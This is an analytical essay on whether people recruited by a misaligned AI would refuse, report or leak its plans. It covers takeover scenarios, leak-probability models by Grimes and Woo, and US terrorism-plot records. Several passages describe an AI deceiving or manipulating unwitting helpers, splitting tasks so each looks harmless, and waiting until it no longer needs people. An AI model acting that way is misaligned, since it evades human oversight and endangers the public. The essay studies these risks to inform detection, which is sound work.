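# Would the people a misaligned AI recruits expose its plans?

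## The argument that human helpers would give an AI's plan away

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Some AI safety researchers worry that a capable enough misaligned AI could try to cause a catastrophe. But an AI has no body, so a plan to do physical harm on a large scale might depend on people to carry out part of it. Those people could refuse, or grow suspicious and tell someone. People who study AI risk disagree about how much protection this gives.

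Someone who wants to kill thousands of people rarely has every skill the job takes, and most of the people who do have the skills want nothing to do with it. Anyone the plotter tries to recruit might also go to the police. The dispute is over whether the same limit would hold back an AI. At least one part of it looks weaker, because a human plotter has to find a chemist and a programmer, whereas a very capable AI could supply that expertise itself. It would need people mainly to do physical work, sign documents and get into locked buildings.

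A human intermediary is a person who carries out part of a misaligned AI's plan, knowingly or not. The hopeful view is that every intermediary is also a tripwire, a person whose refusal, suspicion, report or leak can alert someone able to stop the plan. The plan is exposed when someone outside it learns of it and could act on that knowledge.

### What an AI would need people for

A misaligned AI would most obviously need people for physical work. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) lists errands from an online marketplace where machines hire people, such as checking that a shop address exists, holding up a street sign for a photo, and finding and watering a tree that looks thirsty. These jobs are trivial, but software can't do them alone. AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) already hire people this way. One marketplace, RentAHuman, opened on February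 1, 2026 and had nearly 600,000 registered workers when Built In published *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

An AI may also need someone with a legal identity, because landlords, banks and licensing offices generally want a person who can sign documents and be held responsible in court. It may also need someone with physical access, because laboratories and warehouses let in people with badges, and their staff can do things that no outsider can.

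It is unclear how long these needs will last. Legal identity may be less of an obstacle than it seems. JURIST describes a thought experiment from the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen's 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*, in which a company gradually replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own stock. Dan-Cohen used it to argue that a company does not legally need any humans inside it. Robots may also take over much of the physical work in time.

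Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* is an early statement of the claim that an AI could get the people it needs. Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set aside why AI systems might turn against humanity and asked only whether they would win. He assumed the systems had no more than human-level skill. He roughly estimated that the computing power used to train the first such system could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He answered the objection that these copies would have no bodies by saying that they could operate robots remotely and recruit human allies. He thought they might win allies through manipulation, deception, threats, or honest promises of good treatment once the AIs were in charge. The allies could then rent servers and buy property for them.

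Karnofsky's essay involves enormous numbers of AIs and rather few people. In a version where humanity runs hardly any human-level AIs, a single system starts out with "a few human allies". Karnofsky doesn't estimate how many of the people it approached would reveal its plan. He does consider whether the world would notice in time. He guesses that there would be some warning signs, but compares the situation to revolutions and civil wars, where people can start fighting quite suddenly.

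One reader objected in the comments that the civil war comparison works the other way. People in a civil war have competing interests, while an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, so nearly everyone who saw it coming would have a reason to resist. That seems right about people who understand what they are looking at, but it doesn't apply to helpers who have no idea. A longer reply to the essay, from a self-described non-specialist, questioned how far AIs could get without people. Turning research into products takes repeated prototypes, manufacturing, trials and regulatory approval, and much of that work depends on people. The reply was about commercial products, so it applies only partly to a harmful plan, but it suggests that "a few" allies may be too few.

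### The premises

The counter-argument, that human helpers would give the plan away, needs five premises:

1. The plan needs many people.
2. Each of them has some chance of refusing, suspecting, reporting or leaking.
3. These chances add up, so that a plan with many people in it will probably produce at least one report or leak.
4. The report or leaked information reaches someone able to stop the plan.
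5. That person or institution acts in time.

All five have to hold. The first four get as far as exposure, and the fifth is what turns exposure into prevention.

"Many" in the first premise is vague, and the strength of the argument depends a good deal on how many people the plan needs. If it needs four, the argument may offer little reassurance even when the other premises are true, but if it needs four thousand, fairly weak versions of those premises are enough for the plan to be exposed. It also matters which people are counted. A catastrophe might draw on the labor of thousands who make and ship ordinary goods, most of whom would never handle anything that looked odd to them. They are technically human intermediaries, but it would be a stretch to count them all as people who might expose the plan.

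Simple arithmetic supports the third premise. Even if each helper is very unlikely to expose the plan, the chance that at least one of several hundred will do so can be large. This effect is strongest when helpers decide independently. If shared beliefs or fears tend to keep them all silent together, each additional helper raises the chance of exposure by less.

People who find the argument convincing tend to overlook the fourth premise. Someone who feels uneasy about a job for a client they have never met may not know whom to tell. The police may see no crime, and a marketplace may treat the report as one more complaint. So a helper can report the job without anyone acting on it. As for the fifth premise, a warning helps only if it arrives before the harm and reaches people who can still stop the system.

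### Four events that are easy to run together

A refusal is a decision not to do the task, or to stop partway. A suspicion is a belief that something about the task is wrong, and the person who holds it may never share it. A report is a deliberate message to someone who might act, such as the police, an employer, the marketplace or the company that built the AI. A leak is any other way information about the plan gets out, such as a remark to a spouse, a boast, a photo posted online or a document left on a printer.

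Someone who turns down a job and tells nobody about it doesn't expose the plan. The AI loses a worker and some time, which matters little if ten other people would take the same job. But the person who refused knows about the request, and might mention it later or answer truthfully if an investigator calls. Suspicion alone doesn't expose the plan either. It makes a report more likely, but plenty of people have had a bad feeling about a job and finished it anyway.

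The four also don't have to come in order. Someone can report a plan without refusing to take part, as police informants do when they stay in a group while passing on information about it. A helper can leak information without suspecting anything, by telling a friend about a strange errand. The plan is then exposed only if the friend, or whoever hears the story next, notices what the helper missed.

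If an experiment found that 60% of people refuse a harmful instruction, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't measure how many people would expose a plan, and that number could be far lower.

### Helpers who know and helpers who don't

What a helper can give away depends on whether they are a knowing accomplice, who understands the plan's harmful purpose, or an unwitting helper, who does a task without knowing what it is for.

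A harmless prank can stand in for a plot. Somebody wants the mayor to wake up on her birthday and find the fountain outside the town hall full of rubber ducks, and needs a driver to leave twelve boxes beside it on Friday evening. A driver who is in on the prank knows what the boxes contain, whose birthday it is and what will happen overnight. This driver could end the prank with one phone call, but has agreed to take part, thinks the idea is funny and would share the blame. A driver who is not in on it knows only about twelve light boxes, an address and a fee, and so has nothing to report. But this driver also has no reason to keep quiet, might mention at dinner that it was an odd place for a delivery, and would tell a town official everything if asked.

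So the accomplice knows more but has more reasons to keep quiet. It is hard to settle by reasoning alone whether an accomplice or an unwitting helper is more likely to expose the plan. That depends partly on whether anyone can collect the small oddities that several unwitting helpers notice and put them together. People also move between the two groups. The second driver might lift a lid and see the cargo, and would then have to choose between carrying on and speaking up, quite possibly after being paid.

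The argument is strongest when the plan needs accomplices who know about it, because most people would want no part in a catastrophe that might kill them and their families. If unwitting helpers are enough, the second premise depends on people noticing that something is wrong, which is much harder than objecting to a plan they know about.

### How strong a check?

Some people think that human helpers are a strong check on an AI's plans, because large physical projects take time and leave traces, and a single person with a conscience can be enough to end one. The closest published position comes from Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, who described his team's study of extinction risk in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in 2025. The team judged that an AI would find it "immensely challenging" to cause human extinction through nuclear war,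 engineered pathogens or deliberate warming of the climate. Vermeer lists four things the AI would need: the objective itself, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade humans to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and the ability to carry on without human support. The team concluded that the project would fail if the AI lacked any of them. The Sociable, a technology news site, summarized the requirement about people as deceiving them as well as persuading them, so it includes unwitting helpers too.

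Vermeer's analysis supports this argument less than it first appears to. He identifies the need for human help as an obstacle, but he does not estimate how often people would thwart the AI, and he thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally. He also considered only the death of every human. A catastrophe that killed a small fraction of humanity could require less time and fewer helpers.

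Others think the check is weak. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, considers whether a very large population of brilliant AIs could take over the world. He says the best counterargument is that they would have no bodies. He answers that they could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or build new ones, and that people already do plenty of things for others they have never met in person. Most employees of any large firm do this. This shows that an AI could find people to work for it at a distance, but not that they would keep quiet once the work began to look wrong, which is what determines whether the plan would be exposed.

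The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such dangers, answered RAND more directly. Its *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI could ask a tiny part of the population to make weapons, possibly giving them a bogus reason, and that it would not need to hurry. But the scenario begins after humanity has already lost control. By then the fourth and fifth premises have failed, because a worried helper has nobody to tell who could still do anything. The tripwire argument is about how the AI reached that point and whether it needed people to get there.

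The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, objects to the premise that an AI would need secret help. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that powerful AIs will not have to seize important systems, because humans will hand over control "willingly and enthusiastically". If so, thousands of people may help to put an AI in charge of power grids and supply chains, but they will do it openly, as part of their jobs, so there will be no secret to leak. This seems to be the most serious objection to taking general comfort from the argument, although the argument still applies to any plan that does depend on secret help.

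Another view is that human helpers are a real check on an AI only while it needs human labor, and that this protection fades as robots and automated factories take over the work. Vermeer's list includes both stages, since his AI must win people's help at one point and manage without them at another. A patient AI might simply wait until it no longer needs people. In Karnofsky's main scenario, the AIs mostly behave themselves while people, for ordinary commercial reasons, give them more and more of the economy to run. Someone who holds this view can agree with nearly everything that defenders of a strong check believe about people today and still expect little protection later.

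### Which evidence bears on which premise

Much of the disagreement is about facts, some of which are available. The first premise, that the plan needs many people, depends on how much of the work machines can do and how soon AI could replace the human staff. Mathematical models address the third premise by calculating how fast each person's small chance of exposing the plan adds up as more people take part and more time passes.

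Most of the evidence concerns the second premise. Experiments on obedience and whistleblowing separately measure how often people refuse and how often they report. Frauds, cartels and secret government programs show how long large groups of insiders can keep quiet, although the record excludes schemes that were never discovered. Cases of people recruited remotely by a handler they never met more closely resemble the situation of an AI's unwitting helper.

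Records of terrorist plots cover more of the chain than any other evidence, because they show whether a warning reached the police in time. They are therefore the best evidence on the fourth and fifth premises, and they also help check whether bigger plots are exposed more often. Nearly all of this material is about humans recruiting humans. The few cases in which an AI agent did the hiring are recent, and they are mainly evidence on whether people behave differently when the client is a machine.

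## Mathematical models of how exposure grows with numbers

Of the five premises, the claim that small chances add up is the easiest to turn into mathematics. Suppose a plan needs n human intermediaries, and each of them has the same chance p of exposing it before it succeeds. This chance is the per-person exposure rate. Each person leaves the plan hidden with probability 1 − p. If they all act independently, the chance that every one of them leaves it hidden is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. In all other cases at least one person exposes the plan, so:

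exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that nobody does is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance of exposure. Multiplying 100 by 1% gives the average number of people who would expose the plan, which is one. The chance of exposure is still well below 100% because sometimes two or three people would expose the plan and sometimes nobody would.

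The chance of exposure depends heavily on p, each person's chance of exposing the plan. If p is 0.1%, 100 people give about a 10% chance of exposure, and if it is 0.01%, they give about 1%. Reaching a 95% chance takes roughly 300 people when p is 1% and 3,000 when it is 0.1%. A tenfold error in p therefore leads to a tenfold error in the number of helpers needed to make exposure likely. Nobody knows p for an AI's helpers anywhere near that precisely.

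The chance that any one helper exposes the plan, p, is hard to estimate partly because it combines suspicion, reporting and the response to a report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of helpers notice something odd, 20% of those tell someone, and 25% of those reports reach a person who looks into them. Then p is 0.5%, and 100 helpers give a 39% chance of exposure. If every report reached someone who looked into it, p would be 2% and the chance of exposure would be 87%.

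The formula also applies only if one report is enough to expose the plan. If 100 helpers each have a 1% chance of reporting, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. But if the police or the marketplace act only after a second person complains, at least two helpers must report, and the chance of that is 26%.

### Grimes's model of secrecy over time

The best-known attempt to estimate p is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), by the physicist David Robert Grimes. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories about science, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings, by asking how long so many people could have kept such a secret.

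In his model p is the chance that one person gives the secret away in one year, whether on purpose or by accident. With N people in on it, the chance that at least one of them does so within a year is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

which is the simple formula again. Grimes then treats φ as a steady yearly rate at which fatal leaks occur. He uses a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen at random moments but at a constant average rate, like cars reaching a traffic light. In such a process the chance of no event in t years is e^(−tφ), where e is about 2.718. The chance L that the secret has come out by then is therefore

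L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

Grimes assumes that any leak by a conspirator ends the conspiracy, and he leaves out discovery by outsiders.

Grimes estimated p from three schemes that had come to light. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The third was a scandal over unsound forensic science at the FBI. He assumed that each scheme had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved the equation for p.

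| Scheme | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA PRISM program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics scandal | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He took the lowest rate, about 4 in a million, and applied it to the conspiracy theories. A faked moon landing that involved all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of coming out within 3.7 years. A cover-up of vaccine harms by the 22,000 staff of two public health bodies would have taken about 35 years to reach the same 95% chance.

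Grimes also calculated how many people can share a secret while the chance of exposure stays at or below 5%. The limit is 2,521 people for 5 years, 1,257 for 10 years and 125 for 100 years. For groups of this size, this chance depends almost entirely on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, and each limit comes to about 12,500 person-years.

The paper contained a mathematical error, though the limits above survive it. A conspiracy to hide a single past event needs no new members, so its numbers shrink as people die. Grimes put this shrinking number into an equation that works only for a constant rate. He got curves on which the chance that the secret had already come out rose for some decades and then fell. A reader with the username nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that this is impossible, and compared it to dead patients coming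 back to life. In his *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced tφ with the yearly rate added up over the whole period, as an integral:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ dt)

Results for groups of constant size stayed the same. For a single past event, Grimes originally put the 5% limit at about 650 people, then changed it to 1,328 people within ten years. *Too many minions spoil the plot*, the University of Oxford's press release for the paper, had already given the figure of 650.

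The equation also gives odd results for very large groups. Since φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1 however many people take part, and even at 1, L still takes three years to reach 95%. On this model, a secret known to everyone on Earth would last nearly as long as one known to the staff of NASA. This happens because the equation counts time in years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes's follow-up on the pandemic, converts essentially the same p into a weekly rate and calculates that L would reach 95% in 45 weeks for a plot among 887,000 drug company employees. The yearly version gives about three years for the same group. The two versions agree for a group of a few hundred, so the problem hardly matters for a small plan.

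### A hundred people for one year

A plan that used 100 people for one year would take 100 person-years, less than a hundredth of Grimes's 5% limit. His equation gives it about a 0.04% chance of exposure. Even at the FBI rate, which is 60 times higher, the chance is 2.4%.

People usually quote the model as predicting much faster exposure than it does. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can mathematics help solve conspiracy theory debates?* repeats a remark Grimes made to the Guardian, that "any conspiracy with over a few hundred people rapidly collapses". But his equation gives 300 people a 1.2% chance of exposure over ten years, and the chance would take about 565 years to reach 50%. The confusion probably comes from the limits, which mark where the risk passes 5%, not where exposure becomes likely.

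Ryan Ross, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, made the same kind of check in *Can You Keep a Secret?* Ross calculated that a conspiracy of 100 people would have about a 4% chance of exposure over a century, and that the chance would take about 7,327 years to reach 95%. Many well-known conspiracy theories, including some about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, require no more than 100 conspirators.

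Grimes's paper is a poor source for the claim that an AI's human helpers would expose its plans, unless the plans involve a huge number of people. At his rate, about 36,000 people would have to work for five years before the chance of exposure reached 50%.

The paper also isn't evidence that a small plan is safe from exposure, because Grimes deliberately chose a low rate that favored the conspirators. That suited his purpose, since a hoax that would come out even with unusually discreet staff would certainly come out with ordinary ones.

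### How good is the estimate of p?

The headcounts are the model's most obvious weakness. Grimes counted the entire staff of the NSA as people who could have exposed PRISM, though he accepted that far fewer would have known about it. In the fullest critique of the model, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues that an institution's size doesn't even roughly indicate how many people in it know about a conspiracy. If only 300 people knew enough to expose PRISM, the same calculation gives a value of p 100 times higher, and 100 such people would have about a 4% chance of exposing a plan within a year. A rate based only on people who knew seems more relevant to an AI's helpers, since every one of them handles some part of the plan, whereas most NSA employees had nothing to do with PRISM.

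The rate may also be too high, because Grimes could only use schemes that came to light. Hagen and Ross both object that schemes still hidden may differ from these, perhaps because the people in them had more to lose by talking. Grimes accepts that this could have inflated his estimate, but thinks his generous choices elsewhere more than make up for it. Nobody can check whether he is right, because the size of the bias depends on undiscovered schemes.

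The assumption of a 50% chance of exposure by the date it happened is also weak. If PRISM had only a 5% chance of coming out within six years, as it might have, the true rate would be about 14 times lower than Grimes's figure. One case can't distinguish between these possibilities, and three cases don't help much when one of the rates is 60 times the lowest. In the discussion under nmrqip's comment, another reader, Martin Robbins, said that no general value of p could come from so little data. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none, which is how many there were before. Both have a point, because the estimate is good enough to show that a secret shared by 400,000 people is implausible but is nearly useless for a plan involving 50 people.

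Hagen also disputes the length of the Tuskegee study. It ran from 1932 to 1972, but Grimes counted only from 1947, when penicillin had become available and, in his view, the study became unethical. Hagen answers that doctors were deceiving the men from the start, and that the model should measure how long people kept the secret, whatever they thought of its ethics. Using 40 years instead of 25 lowers the Tuskegee rate to about 2.6 in a million, which would make it the lowest of the three. This flaw is small next to the uncertainty about headcounts. Doctors also published results from the study in medical journals throughout, which is perhaps a more serious problem because it makes the study a strange case for measuring secrecy.

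Hagen objects that a leak often changes nothing. Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that his employer was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward before Snowden. The press and Congress paid some attention, but surveillance on that scale was acknowledged only when Snowden produced documents. In the Tuskegee case, a group of Black professionals wrote an editorial denouncing the study and sent it to two national newspapers, but nothing happened.

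This undermines Grimes's assumption that any leak is fatal. It affects his estimate of p less, because he timed each scheme up to the leak that finally exposed it, so p already measures successful exposures. It matters a good deal for the fourth premise, that a warning reaches someone able to stop the plan. Klein was a technician describing his own workplace, and he still couldn't get the program stopped. A gig worker with a vague story about an odd delivery would have much less evidence to offer.

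The model also assumes that a person's chance of revealing the secret stays constant over time. Grimes (2021) describes the model as "memoryless", which means that someone who has kept a secret for 20 years is exactly as likely to reveal it next year as someone who learned it yesterday. Ross finds this implausible, because past silence is a good guide to future silence. If so, the risk of exposure is highest early on, and an average taken over 25 years understates the risk in the first few months, and therefore the chance of catching a short plan.

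A yearly rate doesn't suit unwitting helpers well. Their job might last an afternoon, and if they speak up, they will probably do so within a few days of it. The simple formula makes more sense for them, with p as each helper's chance of speaking up over the whole plan.

### When helpers share a reason for silence

The simple formula and Grimes's model both assume that people act independently. Ross argues that real conspirators don't, because those at the top can threaten those below, so that one person's silence makes another's more likely. Unwitting helpers are more likely to react alike because of the plan itself than because of threats, since some plans would look strange to nearly everyone who worked on them and others would look ordinary to all of them.

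Suppose half of all possible plans look harmless, and each helper has a 0.01% chance of exposing such a plan. The other half look suspicious, and the chance is 2% per helper. The average rate across all plans is almost exactly 1%. The second-to-last column of this table gives the correct answer, which comes from calculating each kind of plan separately and then averaging the results. Putting the average rate into the simple formula instead produces the incorrect figures in the last column.

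| Helpers | Harmless-looking plan | Suspicious-looking plan | Average of the two | Formula with the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 87% | 44% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 10% | nearly 100% | 55% | nearly 100% |

With ten helpers the mistake barely matters, but with 1,000 it lowers the calculated chance that the plan stays hidden from 45% to almost zero. By that point practically every suspicious-looking plan has already been exposed, so more helpers make almost no difference to those plans. They still make harmless-looking plans more likely to be exposed, but only slowly, because each helper adds so little to the chance.

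The rates in the table are invented, but whenever the per-person rate varies from plan to plan, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the chance of exposure. So a survey or experiment that found an average rate of 1% would not by itself justify the 63% figure for 100 people. It would also have to measure how much the rate varies between kinds of task.

The example also suggests that people trying to detect such plans should focus on the ones that look harmless. With 1,000 helpers, making people twice as likely to report a suspicious-looking plan achieves nothing, since it would come out anyway. Raising the reporting rate for harmless-looking plans from 0.01% to 0.1% lifts the overall chance of exposure from 55% to 82%. Greater individual vigilance might not be enough to do that if each job looks innocent to the person doing it. It would probably take someone who can compare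 many people's jobs, such as a marketplace or an AI company looking through its own records.

### Ross on the "loose lips" argument

Ross mainly examines the familiar argument that a big conspiracy can't be real because someone would have talked. He calls it the argument from loose lips and separates three versions. The epistemic version, which he draws from the philosopher Brian Keeley, holds that we lack good reason to believe in a big secret once we know how many ways it could come out. The alethic version (the word means "concerning truth") makes the stronger claim that any big conspiracy would have come out by now, so theories about big hidden ones are false. The statistical version is Grimes's calculation.

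Ross asks whether to believe alleged conspiracies, while the tripwire argument is a prediction about plans that may never exist. His limits on the argument still apply fairly well. One is that the epistemic and alethic versions don't work for new conspiracies, because leaks and investigations take time. Hagen adds, following the philosopher David Coady, that many conspiracies succeed with temporary and imperfect secrecy. The t in Grimes's equation should therefore stop when it becomes too late to act.

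Ross also objects that none of the versions rules out a small conspiracy that never needs to grow. This objection seems decisive against using the argument as reassurance about every plan, since mathematical models of leaks cannot show that a plan needs many people.

He also objects that the argument ignores any evidence people have that a particular conspiracy is real. Winning the lottery is very improbable, but someone who sees their own numbers drawn on television has good reason to believe they have won. Similarly, an investigator who has found signs of a plot shouldn't drop the case just because nobody has talked.

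How much a lack of exposure should lower an investigator's confidence that a plot exists depends on how likely exposure was. If an investigator starts 10% confident, and a real plot would have had a 63% chance of coming out by now, hearing nothing should lower that confidence to about 4%. If the chance was 0.04%, as in Grimes's model for 100 people over a year, the investigator's confidence should stay at about 10%.

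Ross doubts that anyone can measure p. A proper study would need participants who are unusually dishonest and free of guilt, like the members of a real conspiracy, and who would face life-altering consequences for talking. No ethics board would approve it. This objection is strong for knowing accomplices but weaker for unwitting helpers, who could be almost anyone. Researchers can give ordinary people an odd task, without threatening them, and see whether they mention it to someone.

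### Woo's terrorism model

Gordon Woo works at RMS, a company that models disaster risk for insurers. In *Terrorism Insurance as Insurance Against the Failure of Counter-Terrorism* (2016), Woo gives the estimated chance that American or British intelligence services would stop a terrorist plot through surveillance, by number of operatives. The chance is 26% for one person, 46% for two, 60% for three, 78% for five and 95% for ten. RMS said in an earlier press release, *Success of Terrorist Plots in U.S. is Dependent on Size* (2010), that a plot involving three people was twice as likely to be foiled as a plot involving one.

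These numbers follow the simple formula almost exactly, with p at 26%. Slides from a talk by Woo (2013), *Comparative Risk Assessment of Terrorism and Natural Hazards*, give the reasoning behind them. A plot stays hidden only if none of its members' outside contacts leads to its discovery, so the chance of secrecy is the product of the separate chances.

Grimes and Woo therefore use nearly the same mathematics but get very different answers. For ten people, Grimes's rate gives a 0.004% chance of exposure over one year, while Woo's model gives a 95% chance over the life of a plot. The difference comes entirely from p, which measures different things in the two models. Grimes estimates how often employees of a large institution reveal its secrets. Woo estimates how often an intelligence service finds a way into a plot by following phone calls and messages between suspects and the people they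 know. His figures don't include tip-offs from the public or informants, which he says would raise the chances.

Woo's model describes intensive surveillance of people with links to known terrorists, so its 26% is not the chance that a plotter talks, and it doesn't apply to people whom an AI hires. A courier who picks up a job online has no such links, and no intelligence service has a reason to watch them. The table also comes from a model of terrorists' social networks, not a count of plots that succeeded and failed, so it doesn't establish whether larger plots fail more often.

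Unlike Grimes's model, Woo's work includes an opponent who reacts. After a major attack, governments hire more security staff, recruit more informants and pass new laws, which raises the chance of stopping the next plot. Woo therefore rejects the Poisson process for successful attacks. The same could happen with AI plans. If one came to light, marketplaces and the police would presumably take the next strange report more seriously and the per-person rate would rise for everyone, though this gives no protection against the first plan.

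### Covert networks and the people looking for them

Other researchers model a secret group as a network, with people as points and their contacts as lines. Much of this work concerns a trade-off between secrecy and efficiency. Each contact helps people coordinate but also gives an outsider another way to discover the group, so secrecy tends to slow the work and cause mistakes. Grimes's equation leaves this out by treating the number of people and the length of the plan as separate quantities. In practice, a group that communicates less may need longer to finish, which gives someone more time to expose the plan.

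These models share a weakness with Grimes's estimate. Terrorist networks are covert, so any information used to model them is incomplete, as Plus Magazine notes in an account of research on the subject. Most of the networks that researchers can map are ones that investigators have already found.

The operations researcher Edward Kaplan's *Terror Queues* focuses instead on the investigators. It uses the mathematics of waiting lines, treating plots as customers and undercover agents as the staff who serve them. Each agent is either looking for new plots or busy with one already detected. When many agents are busy, fewer are looking, so new plots go unnoticed for longer. In this model, the chance of catching a plot depends on how many other plots there are and how many agents are available, as well as on what the plotters do.

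The same problem could affect reports about AI agents. If marketplaces and police receive thousands of complaints about odd but harmless jobs, a helper's warning about a dangerous one may go unread until it is too late. The p in the simple formula would then fall as more people spoke up.

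## Records of terrorist plots: who exposed them, and whether size mattered

If every extra person adds a chance of exposure, terrorist plots with more people should fail more often. Researchers can check this because they have compiled records of plots that police stopped as well as attacks that went ahead. Many of these records also include how the police found out, so they help show who exposes plots. However, the people in these plots were mostly knowing accomplices, and most of the records are American.

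### How often police stop plots

The newest American figures come from START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland. Its database covers terrorism, planned hate crimes, attacks on schools and workplaces, and some other planned violence. Kane (2026), in *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States*, counted 2,976 such crimes from 2023 to 2025, including plots that never became attacks. Police foiled 42.3% of them, often because relatives or other community members gave them information, according to HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S*. Terrorist plots alone rose from 235 in 2024 to 332 in 2025, according to START's *August News* (2026).

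The share of plots that police foil varies widely with the kind of crime. In START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (2025), which covers January 2023 to July 2024, police foiled 75% of planned school attacks and 56.8% of 317 terrorist plots. They foiled only 7.7% of a leftover category made up mostly of property crimes against infrastructure.

The figures also depend on what researchers count. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by ISD, a research group that monitors extremism, lists 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in 2025. That total is less than a quarter of START's figure for terrorism. The Irish Examiner's *Europol report warns of 'new phase' of terrorism hitting EU* (2026) lists 22 completed, 20 foiled and 3 failed attacks in the European Union in the same year.

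Studies of more serious plots find higher rates. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots from 1999 to 2009 that aimed to kill or injure people or cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. The authorities had stopped 68 of them. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson, 2017) found that outsiders had completely or partly foiled 82% of 121 plots since 1993.

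These counts leave out plots that nobody discovered and most plots that their members quietly dropped. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets and found only nine that the plotters had called off, though there were presumably many more. If some of those ended because a friend refused to help, the refusal protected people but does not appear in the records.

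### Larger plots succeeded more often

The most direct test of whether size mattered is START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016). It uses the American Terrorism Study, a University of Arkansas database built from federal court cases, and covers 504 plots in the United States from 1980 to 2015. It counts everyone who helped plan or prepare a plot, including people who were never charged, and treats a plot as successful if its members carried it out at least partly. The necessary information was available for 475 of the 504 plots.

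| People involved | Plots | At least partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| One | 205 | 50.2% |
| Two or three | 132 | 60.6% |
| Four or more | 138 | 73.2% |

This is the reverse of what Woo's model predicts. But a plot can fail without being exposed. A lone bomber whose device doesn't go off, or who loses his nerve, counts as unsuccessful even if nobody suspected him. Groups might attract as much attention as individuals, or more, and still succeed more often because they have more people and skills. The brief doesn't separate plots that someone stopped from plots that failed on their own, so it can't rule this out.

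The researchers also counted preparatory acts, such as purchases, meetings and visits to the target. Among the 342 plots for which they had this information, plots with more preparatory acts tended to be less successful.

| Known preparatory acts | Plots | At least partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 147 | 68.0% |
| 3 to 5 | 64 | 60.9% |
| 6 to 10 | 50 | 54.0% |
| More than 10 | 81 | 23.5% |

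The researchers suggest a way to reconcile the two tables. An attack may need about the same number of preparatory acts however many people take part. Someone working alone has to do all of them, while a group can divide them up, so no member does enough to attract attention. The researchers call this "largely conjecture", and the brief never shows preparatory acts and group size together, which a test would need. The explanation also assumes that observers notice a person who does many odd things. If they instead notice each odd act separately, dividing the work shouldn't protect the group.

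Plots with longer planning also succeeded less often, though the decline was uneven. Plots with up to three weeks of known preparation succeeded 83.3% of the time. The rate fell to 66.0% for plots of up to 90 days and to 37.5% for those of 91 to 120 days, then rose to 59.7% for longer ones. The 37.5% figure comes from only 16 plots. Taken together, plots longer than 90 days succeeded 57% of the time, which makes the decline look steady. That fits the idea that longer planning gives people more chances to notice a plot, but the researchers could establish the planning time for only about half of the plots.

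### Did arson and sabotage drive the result?

Environmental extremists were responsible for 126 of the 504 plots, and they mostly burn or wreck property instead of trying to kill people. In *The Mobilization Puzzle*, Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023) classify 92% of the environmental and animal rights crimes in their PIRUS-Plots database as property crimes. The database covers 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes in the United States from 1990 to 2021.

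Police rarely stop crimes like these in advance. In PIRUS-Plots, they foiled 14.4% of property crimes, compared with 63.8% of mass-casualty plots (those meant to kill or injure at least four people). Strom and colleagues found more than 135 attacks on property by environmental and animal rights groups, none of which the authorities had foiled. They left these attacks out of their study for that reason, and because police give such cases lower priority. The pattern is similar in Europe. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2026* (2026), which compiles figures from member states, lists 12 left-wing and anarchist attacks for 2025, mainly on buildings and vehicles. Eleven succeeded, one failed, and police foiled none.

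If groups carried out most of the environmental attacks, those attacks would raise the success rate of larger plots without showing much about whether groups can keep secrets. The START brief doesn't break down its size figures by ideology, but the effect could be big enough to explain why larger plots succeeded more often. Suppose 92 of the 126 environmental plots were successful attacks by more than one person, 64 by groups of four or more and 28 by two or three people. Without those 92, the success rate would be about 50% for plots of every size. The true numbers may be quite different, so this example shows only that the objection is serious.

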